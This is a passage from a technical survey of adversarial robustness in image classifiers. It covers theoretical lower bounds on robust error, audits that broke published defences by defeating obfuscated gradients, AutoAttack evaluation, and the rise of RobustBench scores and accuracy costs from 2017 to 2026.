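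The 82% limit applies only to classifiers whose errors resemble those of current networks, and a better search might raise it. Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous images explain more of the vulnerability than concentration does. In another experiment, they let a robust network decline to answer on the most ambiguous 2% of test images, those with an uncertainty above 0.7. Its robust accuracy on the remaining images rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if it had failed on every removed image. The network was therefore failing on most of the removed images, but they accounted for less than 2 of the 40.5 percentage points of its robust error.

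### Images that an attacker can make identical

Another method gives a lower limit on robust error without assuming anything about a classifier's errors. Two images of different classes conflict if they are within 2ε of each other, because an attacker can move both to a point halfway between them. A classifier can give that point only one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two images. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proved that for two equally common classes, these conflicts determine the lowest robust error any classifier can have.

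For a finite set of images, the calculation pairs off as many conflicting images as possible, using each image at most once. If each class has 2,000 images and this yields 400 pairs, every classifier fails on at least 400 of the 4,000 images under attack, and some classifier fails on exactly 400. For continuous distributions, optimal transport replaces pairing. It finds the way to turn one class's distribution into the other's that moves the least probability between points that don't conflict. The calculation keeps every image's original label, so its results are directly comparable with benchmark scores.

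Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two CIFAR-10 classes. The lowest possible robust error was zero at every ℓ∞ budget up to about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. On MNIST it stayed close to zero until the budget reached 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

With more than two classes, an attacker may be able to make three or more images identical. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) handles this with a linear program that assigns each image a probability of being classified correctly under attack. The program maximizes the average of these probabilities, which may add up to at most 1 within any group of images from different classes that an attacker can make identical. Listing every group takes too long for ten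 classes, but leaving out the larger groups still gives a valid lower bound on the error. At small budgets, a separate upper bound nearly matched it.

For CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues found that the lowest possible error on the training set was zero even at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0. Every change within the usual ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 length below 2.0, so the result covers that budget too. But at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, the best network with mathematically guaranteed robustness had an error of 80%. On a smaller task with images of planes, birds and ships, the error of a network trained with TRADES never fell much below 60% at a budget where the lowest possible error was near zero. Larger networks reduced the error only slightly, and only at the smaller budgets.

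Dai and colleagues counted errors, but engineers usually train networks to minimise cross-entropy, which also depends on the network's confidence. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extended the transport method to cross-entropy and many other losses. For a finite dataset, the extended method gives a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve if the dataset is small enough.

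### Why robust classes must fill very little space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a tiny part of the input space. If the classes are equally common, this holds for all of them.

The proof assumes that all inputs fit in a ball of radius 1. Any input that the classifier robustly gives a certain label must lie inside the region with that label, more than ε from the region's edge. In n dimensions, a theorem about volumes (the Brunn–Minkowski inequality) implies that this inner part has at most (1−ε)ⁿ times the volume of the whole region. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is about 0.9% of the greatest possible length of an image (55.4), so ε is about 0.009. With 3,072 dimensions, the inner part has less than a trillionth of the region's volume.

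Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", in a sense almost opposite to concentration of measure. Their example is a class packed so tightly around one point of a sphere that its density has no upper limit. The formula of Shafahi and colleagues applies only if there is such a limit, so it gives no guarantee here, and a flat boundary robustly separates the class from the rest.

Small volume alone isn't enough, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if, in addition, inputs from each class rarely fall within 2ε of the regions that other classes occupy. They did not measure whether natural images meet either condition. They assume, as Nakkiran did, that people classify images robustly, and infer from this that images fill a small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues provide more direct evidence of small volume,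 since they estimated the class volumes and found them to be tiny.

### Which theorems could still apply to natural images

Concentration of measure explains very little of the fragility of image classifiers at the perturbation sizes used in benchmarks. The theorems about imperfect classifiers are correct, but they guarantee only about one percentage point of extra error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which also covers perfect classifiers, assumes classes are far more spread out than image classes appear to be.

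The evidence against Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues is much weaker. Yang and colleagues argue that the theorem's distribution is unrealistic because its classes are not separated, since the Gaussian features can take any value and the reliable feature is sometimes wrong. But a sample from it would easily pass their separation test. In a sample of 50,000 points from the earlier example, which had 10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.06, two points with opposite labels differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The largest of 10,000 such differences is almost always above 4. Even the closest of the 625 million pairs with opposite labels would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, over 30 times the distance of 0.12 at which an attacker could make them identical.

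The pairing method would also fail on this sample, giving a lowest possible robust error of zero even though every classifier for this distribution has a robust error of at least 5%. In high dimensions, sampled points are so far apart that even a very large sample may contain no conflicts between overlapping classes. The zeros that Bhagoji, Dai and their colleagues found for CIFAR-10 therefore prove only that a robust classifier exists for the collected images, not that one exists for new images.

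Yang and colleagues also point out that Theorem 2.1 requires a budget of at least twice η, the mean of a weak feature, and argue that real budgets are much smaller. But they measured the distance between whole images, which doesn't give an estimate of η. CIFAR-10 could have all the separation they report and still contain thousands of weak patterns, each small enough for an attacker to reverse at 8/255.

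The theorems about scarce data, model size and computation are also consistent with the measurements, and fit them more naturally, because most of these theorems assume that a robust classifier exists but is hard to obtain. Experiments with trained networks can distinguish these explanations from that of Tsipras and colleagues, but distances between images cannot.

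## Defences that were published and then broken

Experiments with trained networks can test the theorems only if their reported robust accuracies are correct, and for many published defences those figures were far too high. Four studies between 2017 and 2020 each re-tested a group of defences, and later work has re-tested individual ones.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 many attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, so researchers tried instead to detect them and have the classifier refuse to answer. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested all ten detection methods from the first seven papers that proposed them. Six were much less effective than reported even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. When the attacker knew the detector and its weights, all ten failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little,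 and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of the detectors was a digit network with an eleventh class, "adversarial", trained on attacked images. It caught 98.5% of new attacks computed on the original, undefended network. Carlini and Wagner then computed attacks on the defended network itself, searching for images that it would place in neither the correct class nor the eleventh. Every attack succeeded, and the average ℓ2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The network had learned to recognise patterns specific to one attack, which were absent from the new attack's images.

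### Hidden gradients

PGD and most other attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can get a high robustness score by making the gradient useless, even if all the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this effect "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

The earlier linear classifier has 3,072 weights of size 0.05, and the best attack at 8/255 lowers its score for an image from 3 to −1.8. Multiplying all the weights by 100 changes these scores to 300 and −180, so every prediction stays the same and the same altered image still fools the classifier. But the size of the loss gradient for each colour value is the size of the weight times the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. That probability falls from 0.047 to about 10⁻¹³⁰, and the 32-bit numbers in common use cannot represent anything below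 about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the image counts as robust. Dividing the scores by 100 before computing the loss restores the gradient.

Published defences hid their gradients in less obvious ways. Athalye and colleagues sorted them into three kinds and found a way around each:

- Some defences contain steps or rounding. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a colour value of 0.66 into the ten digits 1111110000, which stay the same under most tiny changes and then jump. The attack runs the real defence to get its output, but computes the gradient as if a smooth ramp had replaced the steps.
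- Some add randomness, such as resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next, so the attack averages the gradient over many draws.
- Some clean the image first with a long loop of neural-network computations, through which gradients shrink to nothing or explode. The attack computes the gradient from a simpler approximation of the loop, or searches directly among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

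They applied these methods to the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. The nine include one paper intended as a study of detection, not as a defence. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and one partially. For a defence that used a set of image transformations, accuracy under attack on ImageNet fell from over 60% to zero. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move an image towards more probable ones before classifying it, fell from 46% to 9% on CIFAR-10. The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and the team could not lower the figures claimed for either.

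Some of the original papers contained warning signs. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training reportedly kept 80% accuracy against a white-box attack, but only 67% against adversarial images computed on a different network. An attacker with full knowledge could use those same images, so the white-box attack must have been failing. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs, such as a one-step attack that does better than a many-step one, or a network that keeps some accuracy when the attacker may change the image without limit. Their attack reduced the 80% to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

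### Thirteen defences with adaptive attacks of their own

An adaptive attack is designed for the defence under test, with full knowledge of how it works. By 2020 the inventors of almost every new defence had tested it with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether such testing was enough to show that a defence worked. They picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), each illustrating a different idea. They got around all thirteen, and the inventors of twelve confirmed the results.

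Tramèr and colleagues broke published defences with existing techniques. One defence trained several networks to disagree with each other, and its inventors reported a robust accuracy of 48% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, measured with ten steps of PGD. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell to 26%. It fell further to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three tries per image. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original along the decision boundary, and a few repetitions reduced accuracy to zero.

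Another defence looked stronger than it was because its inventors tested it with an attack that had the wrong objective. The defence used an ordinary classifier plus one adversarially trained detector per class, and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class gave a low score. An attacker therefore has to fool the classifier and only that one detector. The original attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was already highest, even if that detector did not match the predicted class. A later attack that aimed the classifier and the matching detector at the same wrong class lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

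A third defence, k-winners-take-all, was designed to hide its gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive and make the loss jump. The attackers averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps. Robust accuracy fell from 13.1% to zero for an ordinarily trained network, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one.

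Some defences kept part of their robust accuracy. Mixup Inference, which averages a network's outputs over blends of the input with other images, fell from about 57% to 43.9%. The adversarially trained network underneath had 42.5% on its own, so the blending had added almost nothing. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept about 15% with ordinary training. Even without the reconstruction step, the team could not get the classifier's robust accuracy below 10%, so training on damaged images seems to give a small amount of real robustness.

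### AutoAttack

Building an attack by hand for every new defence takes expert time, and two experts may get different figures. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put together a fixed test, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four parts:

1. A version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when the loss stops rising, and continues from the best point found so far.
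2. The same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong labels. In its basic form this loss divides the lead of the correct label's score over the runner-up by its lead over the third. With scores of 3, 0 and −1 the ratio is 0.75, and multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at 0.75, so large scores can't hide the gradient.
3. An attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
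4. Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's output scores, so it works even when there is no gradient.

The four parts fail in different situations. One CIFAR-10 network in the study had a standard accuracy of 81.3% and very large scores, as in the example above. The first part alone lowered its accuracy only to 79.7%, which made it look almost perfectly robust, but all four together lowered it to 40.2%.

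Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one, which differed by 0.03 points. It dropped by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. They also tested nine models with random components, averaging over the randomness, and seven lost more than 10 points.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it can miss many adversarial examples. It left a k-winners-take-all network with 18.5% accuracy, while the tailored attack of Tramèr and colleagues left a similar network with almost none. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to defences that reject suspicious inputs. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore lists each defence's accuracy under both AutoAttack and the best attack known, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed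 Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

The most robust MNIST network in the study had a robust accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack and was proven to keep at least 93.32% against any attack within the budget, so AutoAttack overestimated its robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. Few networks have a guarantee that tight, and at large budgets on CIFAR-10 the provable methods of the time were well behind adversarial training.

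### A multi-resolution defence from 2024

Four years later, a defence passed AutoAttack but was later broken. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave a network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise added to each. They attached a small classifier to several of the network's inner layers and combined the results with CrossMax, a rule that stops any one layer or class from dominating. They reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, which would have made the method competitive while needing little computation.

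They also had what looked like evidence against hidden gradients. An unlimited attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced cat-like shapes, as happens with adversarially trained networks but usually not with ordinary ones.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255. They first checked the original attack by rebuilding the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time. They then strengthened the attack in stages:

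| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Removing CrossMax during the search for adversarial examples caused the largest single drop in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the combining rule had been masking the gradient. The cat-like shapes were real but did not guarantee robustness.

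A bug in the first version of the audit let the attack make changes ten times larger than the budget allowed. Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug. The corrected attack saves its altered images to disk, and a separate program checks the size of the changes and tests the images on the original defence. A false claim to have broken a defence is easier to disprove than a false claim of robustness, because anyone can measure the altered images.

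### The noise-and-filter preprocessor of 2026

In June 2026, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues reported in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* that their method ranked second on AutoAttack among the networks on RobustBench. The method adds random noise to every colour value, with a standard deviation of about 46 on the 0–255 scale, then smooths the image many times with a bilateral filter. This filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those with similar colours, so it removes noise but keeps edges. An adversarially trained network then classifies the result.

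The largest network had a standard accuracy of 90.12% and a robust accuracy of 74.32%, compared with 93.68% and 73.71% for the best earlier network without extra processing. But ordinary AutoAttack uses gradients from single draws of the noise. When Stalder and colleagues ran a version that averages over the noise, robust accuracy fell to 73.00%, below the earlier network's score. On their smaller networks, averaging lowered robust accuracy by 2 to 5 points. The method's clearest advantage is that training took about 35% of the computation the earlier network needed.

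The team also designed an adaptive attack that skips the noise and computes gradients through the filter alone, on the reasoning that the noise averages out to zero. That reasoning works for a filter that applies the same weights to every image, but a bilateral filter sets its weights from the differences between neighbouring pixels. Strong noise changes those differences, so averaging many filtered noisy copies does not give the same image as filtering the clean one. The attack also ran for at most ten steps, and only on the smaller networks. The preprocessor still added at least 5.5 points under every attack in these tests. The team suspects that some of its larger gains, at budgets above 8/255, came from hidden gradients in the filter.

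A stronger test would compute gradients through the noise and the filter together and average them over many draws. One of the team's attacks averaged over the noise, but it used only two draws per step. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found that their attack kept improving up to about 100 draws. The stronger test would also run for hundreds of steps, try adversarial images computed on a copy without the filter, and include the largest network.

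A collapse to 11% is unlikely, because the underlying network is adversarially trained. A result like that of Mixup Inference is more likely, where the extra component's gain disappeared but the network's own robustness remained. The gain here is small, since the same architecture without the preprocessor has a robust accuracy of 71.41%, only 1.6 points below the noise-averaged score, although it was trained on three times as much synthetic data.

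### Which defences kept their robustness

The re-evaluations of CIFAR-10 defences at a budget of about 8/255 give a fairly consistent picture:

| Defence | Re-evaluation | Reported robust accuracy | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| Networks combined through error-correcting codes | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |
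| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Multi-resolution ensemble, retrained | Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Croce and Hein | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | Croce and Hein | 56.4% | 53.1% |
| *Fast is better than free* | Croce and Hein | 46.1% | 43.2% |

Adversarial training lost about three points, while the alternatives lost most of the robustness they had claimed. *Fast is better than free* shows that a defence can use little compute and still withstand attacks, but its method is a faster form of adversarial training.

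A defence can be called adversarial training and still fail. Several of the networks with the largest drops in robust accuracy in the study by Croce and Hein were variants of adversarial training, including a fast one by Wang and Zhang that fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. Combining adversarial training with a defence that hides gradients can make the training less effective, as happened with thermometer encoding and k-winners-take-all, because the hidden gradients also weaken the attack used in training.

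If auditors picked easy targets, their results would make the field look worse than it was. The ICLR 2018 study is the least open to this objection, because it covered every eligible defence at one conference. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences by hand, but they reported all of them and had expected at least one, the set of adversarially trained detectors, to survive. Croce and Hein could test only models that they could obtain or retrain, and several inventors did not reply or had nothing to share. Publication also biases the sample, since a defence is more likely to reach a top conference if its inventors have overestimated it. The failure rates therefore describe prominent defences with striking claims, and may not apply to every defence that researchers have tried.

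The auditors were also a small group. Carlini took part in three of the four early studies and in the 2024 one, and Mądry, whose own method had survived, co-authored the study of thirteen defences. However, Croce and Hein independently reached the same conclusion about adversarial training, and its popularity has made it an obvious target for anyone with a new attack.

These failures do not confirm an impossibility theorem, because a successful attack shows only that one particular network had adversarial examples, and a truly robust classifier would have passed the same audits. The inflated scores came from faults in testing, such as too few attack steps, hidden gradients or a badly chosen loss.

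The audits removed the apparent counterexamples to the trade-off. In the main list of Croce and Hein, six CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255 had a standard accuracy above 90%, and the best reported robust accuracy among them was 68.7%. Under AutoAttack, none of the six kept more than 37%. The most robust of all the CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255 kept 59.5%, with a standard accuracy of 89.7%. In 2020, no network on the list was both highly accurate and highly robust, as a trade-off would predict. But this was not a permanent limit. The earlier network that Stalder and colleagues used for comparison is more robust than all of these networks and more accurate than all but one, whose standard accuracy is 0.1 points higher.

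## Benchmark scores from 2017 to 2026: the accuracy cost and the slow rise of robust accuracy

AutoAttack gave researchers a common test for comparing defences from different years. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public leaderboard based on it, with separate lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, ImageNet at 4/255, and CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

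They accept a defence only if its gradients are generally not zero, its output involves no randomness, and it doesn't run an optimisation loop while classifying. These conditions correspond to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues described. The conditions also exclude preprocessors that add random noise, such as the one by Stalder and colleagues. The ranking uses each entry's robust accuracy under AutoAttack or under the best known attack, whichever is lower.

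### From 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

On RobustBench, the TRADES network of 2019 has a robust accuracy nine points higher than the network of Mądry and colleagues, and is about two points less accurate on ordinary images. The next gains came from additional training images. Carmon and colleagues added unlabelled photographs in 2019, and a year later Gowal and colleagues combined extra photographs with a much larger network, WRN-70-16, a WideResNet (a common convolutional design) with 70 layers and a width multiplier of 16. With the extra photographs, this architecture's standard accuracy rose from 85.29% to 91.10% and its robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%.

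From 2021, synthetic images largely replaced the extra photographs. They come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures and can produce them in any quantity. Gowal and colleagues used 100 million of them. In 2023 Zekai Wang and colleagues used 50 million from a better diffusion model and gained about 4.5 points in both standard and robust accuracy. Both teams trained a WRN-70-16 for the same number of passes, so the gain did not come from a bigger network or longer training. Peng and colleagues then changed the network's layout, which added 0.4 points of robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images of higher quality, a somewhat larger network and five times as many passes.

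The highest score for plain adversarial training comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Wu, Song and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. They used the 50 million images from Zekai Wang's team. Their best model is not on the leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10.

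| Network | Year | Main change | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | Training against PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2020 | Extra photographs, larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
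| Zekai Wang and colleagues | 2023 | 50 million better synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Peng and colleagues | 2023 | Redesigned network | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 300 million synthetic images, longer training | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | Vision transformer, longer training | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Among leaderboard entries trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, the highest robust accuracy is 58.09%, 14 points above the 2017 network. None of these entries with a robust accuracy above 55% has a standard accuracy above 88.71%, less than two points better than in 2017. So nearly all the improvement in standard accuracy, and more than half of the improvement in robust accuracy, came with added images and the larger networks and longer training that accompanied them.

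Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the training images by training one transformer design on different mixtures of real and synthetic images and testing it with 40 steps of PGD. Training on real images alone gave a standard accuracy of 77.2% and a robust accuracy of 56.9%, while synthetic images alone gave 94.4% and 73.6%. Adding 10% real images to the synthetic ones changed neither accuracy by more than about 0.2 points.

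They also varied β, the weight of the robustness term in the TRADES loss (the inverse of Zhang and colleagues' λ). Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered standard accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 70.69%, although a higher β should improve robust accuracy at the expense of standard accuracy. Lowering β from 3 to 2 raised standard accuracy by 0.9 points and reduced robust accuracy by only 0.1 points. For this network, there was little trade-off between the two accuracies over the settings they tried.

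### A record that did not survive a tailored attack

A network with MeanSparse added has an even higher AutoAttack score than the transformer. Amini and colleagues introduced MeanSparse in 2024 as an extra step for networks that have already been adversarially trained. It removes small variations of a network's internal values around their averages, on the reasoning that these variations contribute little to accuracy but help an attacker. Adding it to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues raised the AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28% and left standard accuracy almost unchanged, at 93.60%.

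But removing small variations is a kind of rounding. As with thermometer encoding, an attack that computed its gradients from a smooth substitute did better, and robust accuracy fell to 73.10%. The other MeanSparse entries show the same pattern:

| Dataset and network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
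| CIFAR-10, network of Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L transformer | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

In each case, the lowest known robust accuracy with MeanSparse is below that of the original network, so the apparent gain was an artifact of the test. The lowest robust error on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is therefore 26.3%, not the 24.7% measured for MeanSparse with AutoAttack.

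### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Scores are much lower on CIFAR-100. The network by Zekai Wang and colleagues leads the RobustBench list with 75.22% standard accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. The transformer by Wu and colleagues reached 82.45% and 44.07%, which is about seven points higher on ordinary images but only 1.4 points higher under attack.

The ImageNet list uses half the perturbation budget, 4/255, and measures robust accuracy on 5,000 images. In 2019 its best network had a standard accuracy of 62.56% and a robust accuracy of 29.22%. The current leader, a Swin-L vision transformer, has 78.62% and 59.68%.

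A model not on the list does far better. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion parameters, about five times the previous maximum, on more than a billion web images. These images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each image to a numerical summary of its caption, which a separate text network computed.

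Full adversarial training at this scale would have taken too much computation, so the team did most of it on small images with weak attacks. The largest network processed 5.12 billion samples at 84 by 84 pixels, then about 45 million at higher resolutions, where training used three attack steps. In a trial with a smaller network, halving the width and height of the images in the first stage cut that stage's computation by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only about two points.

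Wang, Li and colleagues report a standard accuracy of 83.9% and a robust accuracy of 71.0% for the largest network. The previous record for robust accuracy was 59.6%. The network's accuracy was 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks of size 2, although it was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. But the two accuracies still conflicted in a smaller network trained on ImageNet alone. Using three attack steps instead of one in the final stage raised that network's accuracy under PGD from 50.6% to 52.5% and lowered its standard accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

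### How the baseline changes the accuracy cost

A standard accuracy of 93.68% shows an accuracy cost only in comparison with an ordinary network, and the leaderboard includes only one of these for CIFAR-10. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated the difference for all 186 robust models on the four lists, using several kinds of baseline. Most came from Papers with Code, a website that collects published results:

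- the best ordinary model, the median one, and the median of the top ten, each calculated both with and without models that used extra training data;
- the best ordinary model published by the end of the robust model's own year;
- an ordinary network with the same architecture, or a related one if nobody had published a figure for the same one.

The table gives the mean cost in percentage points. The last column leaves out the related architectures.

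| List | Robust models | Against the best | Against the median | Against the year's best | Same or related architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 11.9 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 29.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

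On ImageNet, robust models lose an average of about 18 points of standard accuracy compared with the best ordinary model, but only half that compared with an ordinary network of the same design. The larger figure also includes the effect of other differences between a typical network and the best one, such as size and training data. An engineer choosing between available models may want the larger figure, but a test of the trade-off theorems needs a comparison that changes only the training method.

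The architecture-matched baselines come closer to this, but many are proxies. Bunzel found a baseline for 184 of the 186 models, and 94 of these baselines come from related architectures. WRN-70-16, for example, has no published ordinary score, so Bunzel used the smaller WRN-40-8's score of 95.34% on CIFAR-10. A larger ordinary network might well score higher, which would make the true loss of accuracy larger.

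On CIFAR-100, a proxy baseline has introduced an error in the other direction. Bunzel puts the top model, a WRN-70-16 with a standard accuracy of 75.13%, at 20.21 points below its matched baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the proxy's score on CIFAR-10. The largest gap from a matched baseline on this list, 34.48 points, equals the difference between 95.34% and the 60.86% of another WRN-70-16. Nine of the 38 entries use this architecture. If all nine have the wrong baseline, replacing it with WRN-28-10's CIFAR-100 score of 80.75% lowers the mean gap from 17.5 points to about 14.0, which is also the mean for exact matches. The lower figure is probably the better estimate.

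Other problems with the study limit what can be concluded from its averages. Removing models trained on extra data should lower the best standard accuracies, but they stay at exactly 99.50%, 96.08% and 91.00%. The 91.00% on ImageNet belongs to CoCa, a model trained on billions of outside images, so the filter evidently fails. Some captions contradict the tables. One gives 64% as the highest standard accuracy of any robust model on CIFAR-10, although many exceed 90%.

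The averages also include old and failed defences. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models have a robust accuracy below 1.4%. The largest drop in standard accuracy, 54.77 points, is for a small network built for provable robustness, which has a standard accuracy of 44.73%. The averages are therefore a poor guide to the best current methods, so it helps to calculate the drop for the leading CIFAR-10 network separately. That network has a standard accuracy of 93.68%.

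| Ordinary baseline | Its standard accuracy | Accuracy cost of the leading network |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 99.50% | 5.8 points |
| Median model | 98.90% | 5.2 points |
| WRN-28-10, as originally published | 96.00% | 2.3 points |
| WRN-40-8, the proxy for WRN-70-16 | 95.34% | 1.7 points |
| WRN-28-10, as listed on RobustBench | 94.78% | 1.1 points |

The two figures for WRN-28-10 differ by 1.2 points, which is more than the smallest drop in accuracy in the table. None of these baselines is a WRN-94-16 given standard training on the same 300 million synthetic images. Such a network might score higher than the smaller WideResNets, so the 1.1-point figure probably understates the drop. The 5.8-point figure probably overstates it, because the best CIFAR-10 models were also trained on huge collections of other photographs.

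*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) provides a cleaner comparison for ImageNet. It reports results from ordinary training for three transformers that also have robust versions on the leaderboard. The ordinary versions have standard accuracies of 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65%, and the robust ones 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76%. The robust versions are therefore about 8 to 9 points lower, close to Bunzel's average, and the gap is widest for the largest network.

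The WRN-28-10 results also show how the gap in standard accuracy between robust and ordinary networks changed over time within one architecture. In 2019, the best robust version on CIFAR-100 had a standard accuracy of 59.23%, 21.5 points below the ordinary network. The 2023 version, trained with synthetic images, reached 72.58%, which narrowed the gap to 8.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gaps were 8.9 and 3.6 points. The gap shrank by about 60% on both datasets, but it is still more than twice as large on CIFAR-100. As in the other comparisons, the later robust networks had extra images that the ordinary baseline lacked, so part of the reduction may come from better data rather than a weaker conflict between robustness and accuracy.

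### Combining a robust network with an ordinary one

MixedNUTS (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) recovers much of the lost standard accuracy without further training by taking a weighted average of the probabilities that a robust network and an ordinary network output for each image.

Suppose the robust network has a weight of 0.6 and the ordinary one 0.4. For an unaltered photograph of a dog, the robust network gives 40% to "horse" and 35% to "dog", while the ordinary network gives 99% to "dog". The weighted average for "dog" is about 61%, so the ordinary network corrects the robust network's mistake. If an attack on a photograph of a dog makes the ordinary network give 100% to "horse" but the robust network gives 90% to "dog", the weighted average for "dog" is 54% and the answer is still right.

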